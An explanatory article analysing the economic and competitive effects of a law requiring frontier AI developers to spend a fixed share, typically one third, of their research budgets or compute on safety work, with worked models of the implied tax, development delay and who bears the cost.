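# Competitive and economic effects of requiring AI developers to spend a fixed share of their budgets on safety

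## The one-third proposal and what developers spend now

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of ability. It devotes large parts of its money, staff and chips to capability work, which is research and training meant to make models more capable, and to answering customers' requests. A smaller part goes to safety work, which involves testing models for dangerous abilities, studying how they reach their answers, training them to behave as intended and guarding them against misuse.

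The safety share is the fraction of a specified budget that goes to safety work. Many researchers think it is much too low, and since 2023 some have proposed a minimum, most often one third. A law that imposed such a minimum would create a safety floor. The floor's effects on costs, competition and the pace of AI development would depend first on which spending counts as safety work, which budget it is measured against, and how far developers are from the minimum now.

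### What the researchers asked for

The best-known version of the call appears in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). Its 25 authors include three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. They released it on 24 October 2023, a week before the first international AI Safety Summit (Insurance Journal, 2023), and *Science* published it the following May.

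Bengio and colleagues call on major technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on a list of research problems and on safety and ethical use more generally. The share applies to AI research and development spending, not to a company's whole budget or its stock of chips. The request is also addressed to governments as funders, and a law aimed at developers would not cover them.

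The list of research problems includes honesty and oversight, reliability in unfamiliar situations, the inner workings of models, bias, tests for dangerous abilities, and defences against people who misuse AI. A company that sells AI to hospitals would pay for some of this research anyway, because its customers want a product that works.

The same sentence describes a third as comparable to the companies' funding for capabilities. If a research budget covered only safety and capabilities, a third for safety would leave twice as much for capabilities, so the comparison fits better if some of the budget goes to neither. Either way, the figure seems to be a rough statement of priorities, and the paper contains no calculation that leads to a third rather than a quarter or a half. It does argue for a large increase, on the grounds that only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern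 safety and that the open problems need dedicated research because training bigger models will not solve them. But publication counts are a poor guide to spending, since companies publish only part of their work.

A statement dated 31 October 2023, from the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, repeats the figure. Chinese and Western scientists met for the dialogue that month near Oxford, in partnership with the Ditchley Foundation. The statement calls for leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI research and development to safety, and for government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. ETO AGORA's *IDAIS-Oxford Statement (2023)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists other demands, including mandatory registration and outside audits of advanced models and immediate shutdown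 procedures for unsafe ones. FAR AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) names Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang as the four conveners. All four also signed the *Science* paper, so the two calls are better counted as one group's view than as independent agreement.

Both texts were appeals, not draft laws. Bengio and colleagues list what governments should compel: registration, access for outside auditors, legal liability for foreseeable harm, and a burden of proof on developers to show that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits. They do not list a spending share. Russell also favored a duty to demonstrate safety, saying in CHAI's press release for the Ditchley meeting, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, that developers who cannot do so "cannot build or deploy their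 systems." Such a duty lets developers look for the cheapest way to reach a required result, whereas a safety floor requires them to spend a set share of their budgets without requiring a particular result.

No law or bill known as of December 2026 sets a safety floor. In September 2026 six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary. The economist Li Gan points out that the accord reserves no compute (the chips and running time a developer uses to train, study and serve its models) for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) is the fullest treatment of the subject so far. Because no floor is in force anywhere, its effects can't be measured directly, and estimates have to come from arithmetic,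 models and comparable rules in other industries.

### Other figures in circulation

In July 2023, before the scientists made their one-third proposal, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to aligning superintelligence over four years. This means getting AI systems that are far more capable than people to pursue the goals their developers intend. Gan cites the promise as a forerunner of today's proposals.

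OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured "to date," which was a fixed amount, so the pledge became a smaller share of the company's compute with every new order of chips. If the secured compute came to 100 units, the pledge was worth 20 units, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread it evenly over four years. Had the company grown to use 200 units in the fourth year, those 5 units would have been 2.5 percent of its compute that year.

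The pledge did not last long enough for this to matter. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team that was to use the compute, after both of the team's leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. The same month, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20 percent, citing people who knew the team's work. OpenAI had published no accounts that outsiders could have used to check whether it had.

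A more recent figure, 25 percent, has much less authority because it comes from a single post by a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, ptd (2026), titled *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. The proposal is interesting mainly because it ties the share to capability. Developers would devote a quarter of their compute to safety once models reach 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite benchmark score, and the share would keep rising with capability. ptd would accept either company commitments or government pressure, and calls 25 percent obviously not enough.

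Unlike the one-third call, this proposal includes a derivation of its numbers. The 25 percent is the midpoint of an estimate that nuclear plants often devote at least 20 to 30 percent of their capital costs to safety. The trigger is based on a comparison between Chernobyl, whose damage ptd puts at $700 billion, and the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, whose damage it puts at $3 billion to $6 billion. The Chernobyl figure is 117 to 233 times as large, or about seven to eight doublings. If danger doubles with every 5 points on the index, an assumption ptd calls heavily simplified, a Chernobyl-sized accident corresponds to a score 34 to 39 points above the 169 that the strongest public model scored at the time of the hack, or close to 205.

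Each step in the post's argument is loose. The nuclear figure is a share of the cost of building a plant with mostly known safety engineering, so it is a poor guide to how much compute an unsolved research problem can usefully absorb. Still, the post specifies when the requirement should start, which the one-third proposal does not. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also uses 25 percent as its example of a minimum for safety compute, within a larger plan for slowing development.

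### The likeness to bank capital

Banking regulators have long used a similar rule. They require a bank to fund part of its lending with capital, chiefly shareholders' money, and set the minimum as a ratio to the bank's assets, weighted by risk. The basic minimum under the international Basel rules is 8 percent, so a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets needs $8 billion of capital, and $16 billion if those assets double. A safety floor would likewise rise in proportion to a developer's budget, whereas a fixed licence fee or a single compulsory test would take up a smaller share of the budget as the developer grew.

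A bank lends out its $8 billion of capital and earns interest on it, whereas an AI developer would have to spend the money set aside for safety. If the bank's borrowers default, its shareholders take the loss before depositors do. The capital rule costs the bank only the gap between what shareholders and lenders charge for their money. If that gap were 5 percentage points, using $8 billion of capital in place of debt would cost $400 million a year.

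A developer required to put $8 billion a year into safety work spends the full amount and gets back only what the work is worth to it. In this example, the outlay is twenty times the bank's cost. Studies of small increases in capital ratios, of a few points, can suggest how firms respond to a ratio, but not how strongly they would respond to a safety floor.

### A third of which budget

The one-third share can be calculated from research spending, total spending, all compute, or only the compute used for research. This choice changes how much a developer would have to spend on safety more than most people would guess.

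An imaginary developer spends $10 billion a year, $8 billion of it on compute. It divides the compute as Gan assumes in the reference case, with 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. The remaining $2 billion pays for capability researchers ($0.9 billion), safety researchers ($0.1 billion) and everything else, such as sales and administration ($1 billion). This developer would spend $5.4 billion on research, including $0.5 billion on safety.

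| Base | Size of base | Safety work now | Safety share now | One third of base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $4.4 billion | $0.4 billion | 9.1% | $1.47 billion |
| Research spending | $5.4 billion | $0.5 billion | 9.3% | $1.80 billion |
| All compute | $8.0 billion | $0.4 billion | 5.0% | $2.67 billion |
| Total spending | $10.0 billion | $0.5 billion | 5.0% | $3.33 billion |

The wording of Bengio and colleagues corresponds to the second row, $1.8 billion. A legislator who meant the same thing but wrote "a third of spending" would require the amount in the last row, which is nearly twice as much and equals 62 percent of this company's research budget. If the company changed nothing for its customers, it would then spend more than one and a half times as much on safety research as on capability research, which nobody who signed the 2023 calls asked for.

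A compute base ignores salaries, so a developer could satisfy it by running enormous safety experiments with a handful of researchers, even if more researchers would have done more good. A spending base lets the developer choose how to divide the money between compute and researchers. Compute is easier to check, though. Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

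It is easy to count chips but harder to determine what they were used for. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers log and classify every workload, publish the totals (every two weeks, for example) and submit them to an outside auditor. They count any compute with a positive effect on capabilities as capability compute, even if the same work also improves safety, and they concede that this definition has many edge cases.

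The measured safety share depends heavily on how those edge cases are classified. Suppose that out of 100 units of research compute, 6 go to work that only makes models safer, and 15 go to work that makes them both safer and more useful, such as training them to follow instructions faithfully. The safety share is 6 percent on the strict definition, but a regulator who counted the mixed work as safety work would record 21 percent for the same allocation of compute.

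### What developers spend now

The best measurement of an actual safety share covers one company for one week. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, set out three things that developers could report to the public, including how they allocate compute. The measures were meant to support a coordinated slowdown by leading developers, which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a few days earlier.

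The 6 percent figure is a rough estimate. Gan notes that it relies on best-effort labels, and that Anthropic plans its compute as a single pool "rather than by individual workload", so the company had no existing accounts that showed a safety share. A large training run in the week of the count, or a gap between two runs, could change the figure considerably. It also leaves out salaries. Anthropic has said that it plans to let outside evaluators verify measures like this one. No other frontier developer is known to have published a comparable figure, so it is unclear whether 6 percent is high or low for the industry.

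The safety share also depends on whether it is measured against research compute or all compute. By Gan's reading of Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at most 27 to 38 percent of the company's compute spending goes to serving paying customers. If all the rest were research, 6 percent of research compute would be about 4 percent of the total.

The made-up disclosure that Dean and Larsen use to illustrate their scheme happens to give a similar share. The developer spends 64 percent of its compute on capability research and 4 percent on other research, so the other research makes up 5.9 percent of the two together. Another 4 percent goes to classifiers, programs that watch for misuse while customers use the models. If a rule counted the classifiers as safety work and added them to the base, the share would be 11 percent.

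Monitoring could soon become a bigger item than safety research. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026 and said that new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute it needs. This figure covers ongoing monitoring and doesn't measure how much safety research OpenAI does. If the overhead applied to all of a developer's research workloads, every 100 units of ordinary work would require 20 units of monitoring. Monitoring would then be one sixth of the total, which is half of the proposed one-third share, before the developer spent anything on safety research.

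Economists call a requirement binding when it makes a firm do more than it would have chosen. A floor of one third would bind very tightly at the share Anthropic reported, since it is more than five times as high. If monitoring and mixed work counted as safety spending, a developer might already be most of the way to one third, and much of the law's effect would be to relabel existing work.

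## How a fixed share acts as a tax on capability work

A developer that is exactly at a safety floor must spend more on safety whenever it expands its capability work, so each extra dollar of capability work costs it more than a dollar. Economists call this an implicit tax, because the rule makes an activity more expensive without any money going to the state. The size of the tax and the developer's response to it determine how much capability work a floor would remove and how many months it would add to AI development.

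### The size of the tax

If research consists only of capability work and safety work, a rule that at least a fraction s of research spending must go to safety leaves at most 1 − s for capability work. Each dollar of capability work therefore requires at least s/(1 − s) dollars of safety work. If s is one third, that is 50 cents.

The developer does not lose the whole 50 cents, since safety work has some commercial value. It can make a model more reliable, or prevent an accident that would have driven customers away. Call the value to the developer of the last dollar of safety work v. The developer loses 1 − v on that dollar, and the tax on a dollar of capability work is

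(1 − v) × s/(1 − s)

A one-third floor requires a developer to spend at least 50 cents on safety for every dollar it spends on capabilities. This acts as a tax of 20 cents on each dollar of capability work if the last dollar spent on safety returns 60 cents to the developer, or 50 cents if it returns nothing.

The formula also correctly gives a tax of zero for a developer that already spends more on safety than the law requires. Without the law, a developer would keep adding safety work until another dollar of it brought in only a dollar, which is the point where v equals 1 and 1 − v is zero. The tax falls only on developers that would have stopped below the floor, because they must buy safety work that is worth less to them than it costs.

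| Floor | Safety work needed per capability dollar | Tax if the last safety dollar is worth 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 cents | 6 cents |
| 20% | 25 cents | 13 cents |
| 25% | 33 cents | 17 cents |
| One third | 50 cents | 25 cents |
| 50% | $1.00 | 50 cents |

The tax rises faster than the floor does. Raising the floor from a third to a half would double the tax if v stayed constant, and in practice would more than double it, because v would fall as the developer worked through its more useful safety projects. If the law required a third of all spending instead of research spending, it would tax sales as well as research, because each dollar spent on serving customers would require another 50 cents of safety work.

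### One developer, several responses

The remaining calculations apply Gan's assumed allocation to a developer with 100 units of compute: 50 for capability work, 5 for safety work and 45 for customers. They exclude salaries, and because every unit of compute costs the same, units can stand for dollars.

In the estimates Gan collects, research and development made up about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 and about 60 percent of Anthropic's. The share spent on serving customers hardly matters, because a floor on research acts on the ratio of safety work to capability work, which is 5 to 50 in the example.

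Before the law, the developer spends 10 cents on safety for every dollar of capability work, for a total of $1.10. A safety floor of one-third of the budget raises the 10 cents to 50 cents and the total to $1.50, an increase of 36 percent. How far the developer cuts back depends on its elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which it reduces capability work for each 1 percent rise in the cost. With an elasticity of e, capability work falls from 50 units to 50 × (1.10/1.50)^e.

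| Elasticity | Capability work | Change | Safety work | Research budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | none | 25.0 | 75.0 |
| 0.5 | 42.8 | −14% | 21.4 | 64.2 |
| 1 | 36.7 | −27% | 18.3 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 26.9 | −46% | 13.4 | 40.3 |

If the elasticity is one, the research budget stays at 55 units, and the developer moves 13.3 of them from capability to safety. If it is below one, the budget grows, and the extra units have to come from customers or new investment. If it is above one, the budget shrinks. The developer then meets the floor partly by doing less research overall, and it buys less safety work than a less responsive developer would. Even in the last row, safety work is 2.7 times its old level.

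The two approaches agree in the elasticity-one case if the value of the last safety dollar falls in inverse proportion to the amount of safety work, even though the package price of $1.50 seems to ignore v. Under that assumption, the last safety dollar is worth a full dollar at the 5 units the developer chose for itself and 27 cents at 18.3 units. The formula then gives a tax of 73 percent of 50 cents, or 36 cents on the dollar, the same 36 percent as before. A developer that got more out of the extra safety work would face a smaller tax. If v were 60 cents, for example, the tax would be 20 cents and would cut capability work by 17 percent instead of 27.

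The size of the cut also depends somewhat on how much a company already spends on safety. Anthropic's 6 percent safety share equals 6.4 cents of safety spending per capability dollar, if the rest of its research compute was capability work. A one-third floor would then cut its capability work by 29 percent at an elasticity of one. If a regulator used a broader definition of safety and credited the company with 20 cents, the cut would be 20 percent.

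### How research spending responds to its cost

The closest empirical evidence on the elasticity comes from tax credits for research and development, which make research cheaper. The US credit dates from 1981, and economists have compared research spending before and after the credit changed, and among companies that could use it to different degrees. Hall and van Reenen (1999), in *How Effective are Fiscal Incentives for R&D?*, reviewed these studies and concluded that a dollar of credit leads to a dollar of additional research. In the later American studies, the estimated elasticity was about one, perhaps higher.

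Research spending responds slowly to changes in its cost. *Do R&D Tax Credits Work?* (Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen, 2000) used changes in the tax laws of nine rich countries between 1979 and 1997. It estimated that a 10 percent fall in the cost of research raised spending by only 1 percent at first, but by just under 10 percent in the long run.

The first of those numbers may be a poor guide for AI, even though the scenarios that people worry about play out over a year or two. At an elasticity of 0.1, a one-third floor would reduce capability work by only 3 percent, but the research budget would have to grow by about a third at the same time. The comparison with tax credits is weak here because a company can respond to a credit at leisure or ignore it, while a floor would apply from a fixed date, and a developer cannot quickly buy a third more research compute. According to Gan, Anthropic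 has reported that it gets most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well before use. If it also left its customers' share unchanged, its research budget would not grow, and the floor would cut capability work by 27 percent, the same as at an elasticity of one.

Newer evidence points the other way. *How effective are R&D tax incentives?* (Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues, 2025) combines research surveys with tax records from 19 countries for 2000 to 2021 to explain why country-level studies find elasticities of about 0.5 while several recent studies of individual firms find 1.5 to 4. One reason is that fewer than half of the companies doing research in an average country and industry receive the tax relief. The other is that elasticities vary between companies. They are above 1.5 for small and medium-sized firms that do relatively little research, but close to zero for firms that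 are both large and research-intensive.

Frontier developers are among the largest and most research-intensive companies. Taken literally, the result implies that they would cover the cost of a floor entirely by enlarging their research budgets, leaving capability work almost untouched. However, Appelt and colleagues attribute much of the difference between firms to credit, with small companies responding strongly because they are short of money for research, which large ones usually aren't. A developer that has to raise outside money every year to pay for chips may behave more like the small companies, whatever its size.

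The studies also concern much smaller changes in cost. Based on the figures in Hall and van Reenen, the American credit reduced the cost of research by about 3 or 4 percent in its first two years, whereas a one-third floor would raise the cost of capability work by 36 percent in the example. Nobody has observed a shock of that size. The evidence also comes from cost reductions rather than increases, at companies that were mostly not competing for a single prize, so rivals' behavior could change the result.

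Relabelling may be the largest problem. When research is tax-favored, companies classify more of their spending as research. Hall and van Reenen report that American officials audited almost 80 percent of returns with a research credit and reduced the claims by about 20 percent on average. Some of the measured response to credits is therefore relabelling rather than new research. A floor on safety spending would create an even stronger incentive to relabel. The developer in the example could comply on paper by reclassifying 13.3 of its 50 units of capability work as safety work, without changing how it used any of its chips.

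All this makes the elasticity very uncertain, somewhere between zero and two. A value of one is a reasonable working figure, mainly because it is also the elasticity for a developer whose research compute is temporarily fixed.

### From a spending cut to months

A 27 percent cut in capability work does not make development take 27 percent longer. Gan models the pace of capability research as

pace = φ × (x × K)^ε

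Here K is all the compute a developer has installed, x is the share it gives to capability research, and φ is the productivity of that research, which rises as stronger models help with it. The exponent ε measures how strongly the pace responds to compute. Gan sets it at one half, so four times the compute gives twice the pace, and 73 percent of the compute gives about 86 percent.

Since compute keeps growing, the loss in time is smaller than the loss in pace suggests. To find it, one has to add up research over the whole period. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, does this for a scenario in which installed compute doubles every six months. The scenario runs from the point where AI automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, a figure that comes from a worked example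 by the AI Futures Project and is an assumption, not a forecast. With x now counted in percent of compute, the time T that a slower developer needs, in months, follows from

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

The bracket at the end comes to 1.83, which measures the research the full-speed developer has to complete. For a developer working at 86 percent of that pace, the bracket has to reach 1.83 divided by 0.86, or 2.14. Then 2^(T/12) = 3.14, so T is 19.8 months. The productivity term φ drops out because both developers pass through the same levels of capability.

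A one-third floor adds about 1.8 months to an 18-month period if the elasticity is one. In Gan's illustration, a developer that halves its research share takes 22.1 months. The table gives the results for the other elasticities and the time compute growth would need to make up for each cut.

| Elasticity | Cut in capability work | Growth needed to make it up | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.3 months | 18.9 months |
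| 1 | 27% | 2.7 months | 19.8 months |
| 2 | 46% | 5.4 months | 21.7 months |

Gan's exponent is a guess, and the values tested in the papers range from 0.3 to 1. In the elasticity-one case, the developer finishes after 19.3 months at the low end of that range and 20.4 months at the high end, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact value. The assumption that safety work does nothing for capability is a bigger problem. If a quarter of safety work also advances capability, the required share reduces the developer's effective capability work by about 20 percent, and the developer finishes after 19.2 months. Gan finds that this spillover matters more to a regulator who has to fix a share in advance than uncertainty about how productive safety research will be, because spillover changes how much delay a given share causes.

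### A lower level and the same growth

The delay is small because a fixed share reduces capability compute by the same fraction as that compute grows. Without the floor, the developer's capability compute would be 50 units at the start, 100 after six months, 200 after a year and 400 after eighteen months. With the floor and an elasticity of one, it would be 36.7, 73, 147 and 293 units. This is always 27 percent lower but still doubles every six months, so the developer would reach each level of compute 2.7 months later than it would without the floor.

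In Gan's model, those 2.7 months are also the longest delay the floor can cause. The delay grows to 1.8 months over an 18-month period and 2.4 months over a 36-month one. The maximum would be higher if compute grew more slowly. If compute doubled once a year, the developer would need 5.4 months to grow back to where it had been, and work that would otherwise take 18 months would take 20.3. If compute did not grow at all, the same work would take 21 months.

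Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) reach a similar conclusion about growth in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, which is not about safety floors. An AI model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. In their analysis, the horizon depends on training compute and on the efficiency of algorithms, which improve through experiments that also need compute. Compute and horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. From this they derive that the two growth rates are proportional, so if compute grows half as fast, time horizons do too.

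Whitfill and colleagues checked one implication of the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share their algorithms. Models with more compute had longer horizons, roughly as the theory requires, although the relation flattened somewhat among the largest models. They call the evidence limited.

A floor of constant size would not change the growth rate in their model either. It would delay the compute path by 2.7 months and, after a period of adjustment, delay time horizons by the same amount. That lag can still look large on a given day. The evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the models of a developer 2.7 months behind can handle tasks only about 60 percent as long.

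Slower growth in compute can delay capabilities by years, far longer than the weeks or months caused by a one-time change in its level. When Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, the predicted arrival of models that can do month-long tasks moved from 2029 to 2033. The length of tasks that AI can complete has since grown faster than in the data behind those dates, and the forecast excludes the possibility of AI speeding up its own development through better software alone. The dates therefore deserve little weight, but the large difference between the two delays is still informative.

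A floor could still affect growth in two ways. First, the law might raise the share over time, as the LessWrong proposal for a floor tied to capability would. Raising it from a third to a half of a given research budget would cut capability work by another quarter, equivalent to 2.5 months of growth, and a share that kept rising would slow development for as long as it rose. Second, the floor might make AI companies less attractive to investors, so that the companies bought chips more slowly. Gan's models take the growth of installed compute as given, so they cannot be used to predict whether this would happen.

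### A real tax and a tax credit

An actual tax of the same size would reduce safety work, whereas the floor increases it. Suppose the government charged 40 cents on each dollar of capability work and set no floor. The package would again cost $1.50, and at an elasticity of one the developer would again cut capability work to 36.7 units. But it would still buy only 10 cents of safety work with each dollar of capability work, so its safety work would fall from 5 units to 3.7. The government would collect 14.7 units. Under the floor, the developer spends those 14.7 units on safety work instead, for a total of 18.3.

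The government could spend the revenue on safety research elsewhere. Gan mentions that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, should fund such research. Researchers at universities and public institutes would have less access to the newest models than the developer's own staff, but also less reason to avoid unwelcome findings.

Under a spending floor, the developer chooses what safety work to buy and keeps the results. The cheapest way to comply is to pick safety projects with a high v, meaning those that help sell the product. This makes a floor less burdensome than a tax, but the research the public most needs may be work that no customer will pay for. Hall and van Reenen raise a similar objection to research credits, because companies use them first for the projects with the highest private returns.

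A tax credit for safety research, by contrast, lowers the price of safety work without taxing capability work. The *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25 percent credit for research on AI security and responsible development, to complement existing research incentives. To qualify, a company would have to spend more on such research than in the previous year and publish its findings. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported in March that the group wanted Republicans in Congress to include the credit in that year's budget package.

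The scheme is voluntary and fairly broad. *AI Security Tax Incentives*, an explanation by Haykel from the same group, lists eight qualifying areas, including alignment, interpretability, privacy and fairness. A company would also have to maintain a public plan for handling dangerous capabilities.

Haykel gives the example of a company with $1 billion of pre-tax income and $40 million of qualifying research, which produces a figure of $10 million. It is not clear how this figure would affect the company's tax. An ordinary credit would take $10 million off the tax bill. But Haykel describes the $10 million as income that becomes exempt from tax, which would save only $2.1 million at the federal rate of 21 percent. The subsidy would then be about 5 cents per dollar of qualifying research instead of 25.

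For the developer in the example, a true 25 percent credit would lower the price of a dollar of safety work to 75 cents. At an elasticity of one, safety work would rise from 5 units to 6.7, and the safety share of research from 9 percent to about 12. Raising the share to a third, with capability work unchanged at 50 units, would take an 80 percent credit. The developer would then do 25 units of safety work and the government would pay for 20 of them, or $1.6 billion a year for a company with $8 billion of compute. If large research-intensive firms barely respond to tax incentives, as Appelt and colleagues found, even a very generous credit might not raise the share to a third. A floor doesn't depend on the company's response in the same way, because the company must reach the required share however little it wants to.

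The condition about last year's spending stops a company from collecting the credit without spending more, but each increase raises the baseline for the following year. Hall and van Reenen describe the same difficulty with general research credits, where a moving baseline can discourage companies from expanding. In the United States, a change in the definition of the baseline around 1990 affected the cost of research more than the introduction of the credit had in 1981. In Haykel's example, the credit also covers the full $40 million once the company passes its baseline, so the last few dollars needed to reach that point would be worth millions, while each additional dollar would be worth only 25 cents.

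A company without taxable profits gains nothing from an ordinary tax credit. For developers operating at a loss, Haykel suggests making the credit refundable, so that the government pays them any amount beyond the tax they owe, or letting them sell or transfer it.

A credit would not slow capability work and could speed it up slightly. If the developer keeps buying 10 cents of safety work with each dollar of capability work, the credit reduces the combined cost from $1.10 to $1.075. At an elasticity of one, capability work then rises by about 2 percent.

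## Who pays: capability research, customers or investors

A safety floor would specify how much safety work a developer must do, but not how to fund it. The developer could cut capability research, cut the compute that serves customers, or ask investors for more money. Development would slow only if the developer cut capability research, so the same law could have quite different effects at two companies that both comply.

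### Meeting the floor without slowing research

The same developer, with 50 units of compute for capability work, 5 for safety work and 45 for customers, can meet a one-third floor on research without cutting its capability work. It raises safety work from 5 units to 25, so research grows from 55 units to 75 and a third of it is safety work. The whole reduction falls on customers, who get 25 units instead of 45. New models arrive on the same dates as they would have without the law.

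| Who pays | Capability work | Safety work | Customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (before the law) | 50.0 | 5.0 | 45.0 | 100 |
| Customers | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 100 |
| Capability research | 36.7 | 18.3 | 45.0 | 100 |
| Investors | 50.0 | 25.0 | 45.0 | 120 |

If the compute for safety comes out of capability research, 18.3 units of safety work are enough, because the floor is a ratio, so the requirement shrinks along with capability work. This is the elasticity-one case, which adds about 1.8 months to an 18-month period. If investors pay for extra compute, neither capability research nor customers lose any, but the developer has to buy 20 percent more compute.

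The cut to customers looks less drastic when compute is growing. If installed compute doubles every six months, customers are back to their old amount after about five months, though they still have less than they would have had without the floor. A broader base would leave them with less compute. If the floor were one third of all compute, a developer that protected its capability work would have only 16.7 units left for customers.

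### What each source costs

Gan compares how much taking safety compute from customers or from capability research can lower the risk of catastrophe (a permanent loss of human control over AI) for a given loss of customer services. Gan assumes that the value of those services rises with the quality of the models and with the square root of the compute that customers receive. Cutting customers' compute by 44 percent, from 45 units to 25, would then reduce its value by only 25 percent, because customers give up the least valuable uses first.

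Customers also lose when safety spending comes out of capability research, because better AI models reach them later. In the model, capability research stops once AI surpasses human scientists in every field. This frees a great deal of compute, and customers wait longer for that too.

Slower capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also keeps the developer at each dangerous level for longer. In Gan's base case, the extra time reduces risk much more than the longer exposure increases it, so a unit of safety compute taken from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than a unit taken from customers.

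Whether the next unit of safety compute should come from customers or capability research depends mainly on how much compute customers can use at the end of the period. If they can use more than 63.5 percent of the total, it should come from customers, because finishing sooner is worth a lot to them. Below 63.5 percent, it should come from capability research. Gan works through one case in which customers can use 95 percent, which is everything except safety research, and another in which they can use only the 45 percent they had at the start.

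The main results cap customers' losses at 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the extra safety compute comes from customer services, a constant safety share can then rise from 5 percent of all compute to 14.8 percent, which lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 58 percent. If the developer does most of the safety work early, the risk falls to 51 percent for the same loss of services. The early plan starts with more than a third of compute on safety and returns to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. It works better because knowledge gained early reduces nearly all of the later danger, and because customers give up less while compute is scarce and the models are weaker.

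These percentages are scenario judgments, not measurements. The 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example, which also puts the risk at 40 percent under a stricter safety regime. Gan treats that 40 percent as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research to match. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the early plan lowers it to 14 percent and the threshold stays at 63.5 percent. The comparison between customers and research is therefore more reliable than the level of risk, though it also has weaknesses.

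The same formulas apply to a constant one-third floor. The table shows the services lost as a percentage of what customers would have received over the 18 months.

| Who pays | Risk of catastrophe | Delay | Services lost if customers can use 95% of compute at the end | Services lost if they can use only 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 46% | none | 25% | 25% |
| Capability research | 47% | 1.8 months | 33% | 18% |

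The risk is almost the same whichever source the developer picks. A developer that cuts capability research does less safety work, but the delay gives that work more time to take effect. So within this model, a regulator who cares only about risk has little reason to prefer either source. Customers have more reason to prefer one, but which one depends on how much compute they can use at the end.

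The floor also reduces risk inefficiently in this model. The early plan reaches 51 percent using 11.5 percent of services, while the customer-funded floor uses more than twice as much for another five points. The floor requires the same share in the last month as in the first, even though little danger then remains for new knowledge to reduce. The case for early spending depends partly on Gan's assumption that what matters for safety research is its share of compute, not the amount. If larger amounts of compute also made safety research more productive, waiting would be less of a disadvantage.

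### What would change the answer

Several plausible changes to the inputs reverse the conclusion about whether customers or capability research should take the cut. If research uses more than 64 percent of compute, cutting it causes so little delay that research should take the cut however much compute customers can use. The same holds if the pace of research responds only weakly to compute, with an exponent below 0.31 instead of one half. If research uses less than 42 percent of compute, or the exponent is above 0.85, customers should take the cut even when they can't use any of the freed compute.

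The answer also depends on how productive safety research is. If it is a tenth as productive as assumed, extra time does less good than the longer exposure does harm, so customers should pay in both cases. But if nine tenths of safety knowledge comes from experience that needs no dedicated compute, slowing down is a better way to gain knowledge than buying compute, so the money should come from capability research.

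The weakest input may be the square root, which is an assumption about how quickly extra compute loses value for customers. Gan calls it a choice, not an estimate. With a fourth root, the value falls off faster, and the safety money should come out of capability research in every case. The available evidence on demand for AI services points in that direction, although it covers only short-run responses.

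The size of the cut also matters, because each further unit of compute taken from customers harms them more than the last. Even if customers can use all the freed compute, taking it from capability research does less harm once the customers' share falls to 22 percent. If a one-third safety floor comes entirely out of the customers' share, they keep 25 percent, slightly above that threshold.

### What developers' accounts show

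Real developers may not be able to follow the customer-funded example, because it depends on how much compute they already use to serve customers. If capability research takes more than two thirds of a developer's compute, the required safety work needs more than a third, so the developer has to slow its research or buy more compute even if it stops serving customers altogether.

Some developers may be close to this limit. Gan cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024. That left about a quarter for everything else, far from the 45 units in the example, although the research share had fallen to about half by 2025.

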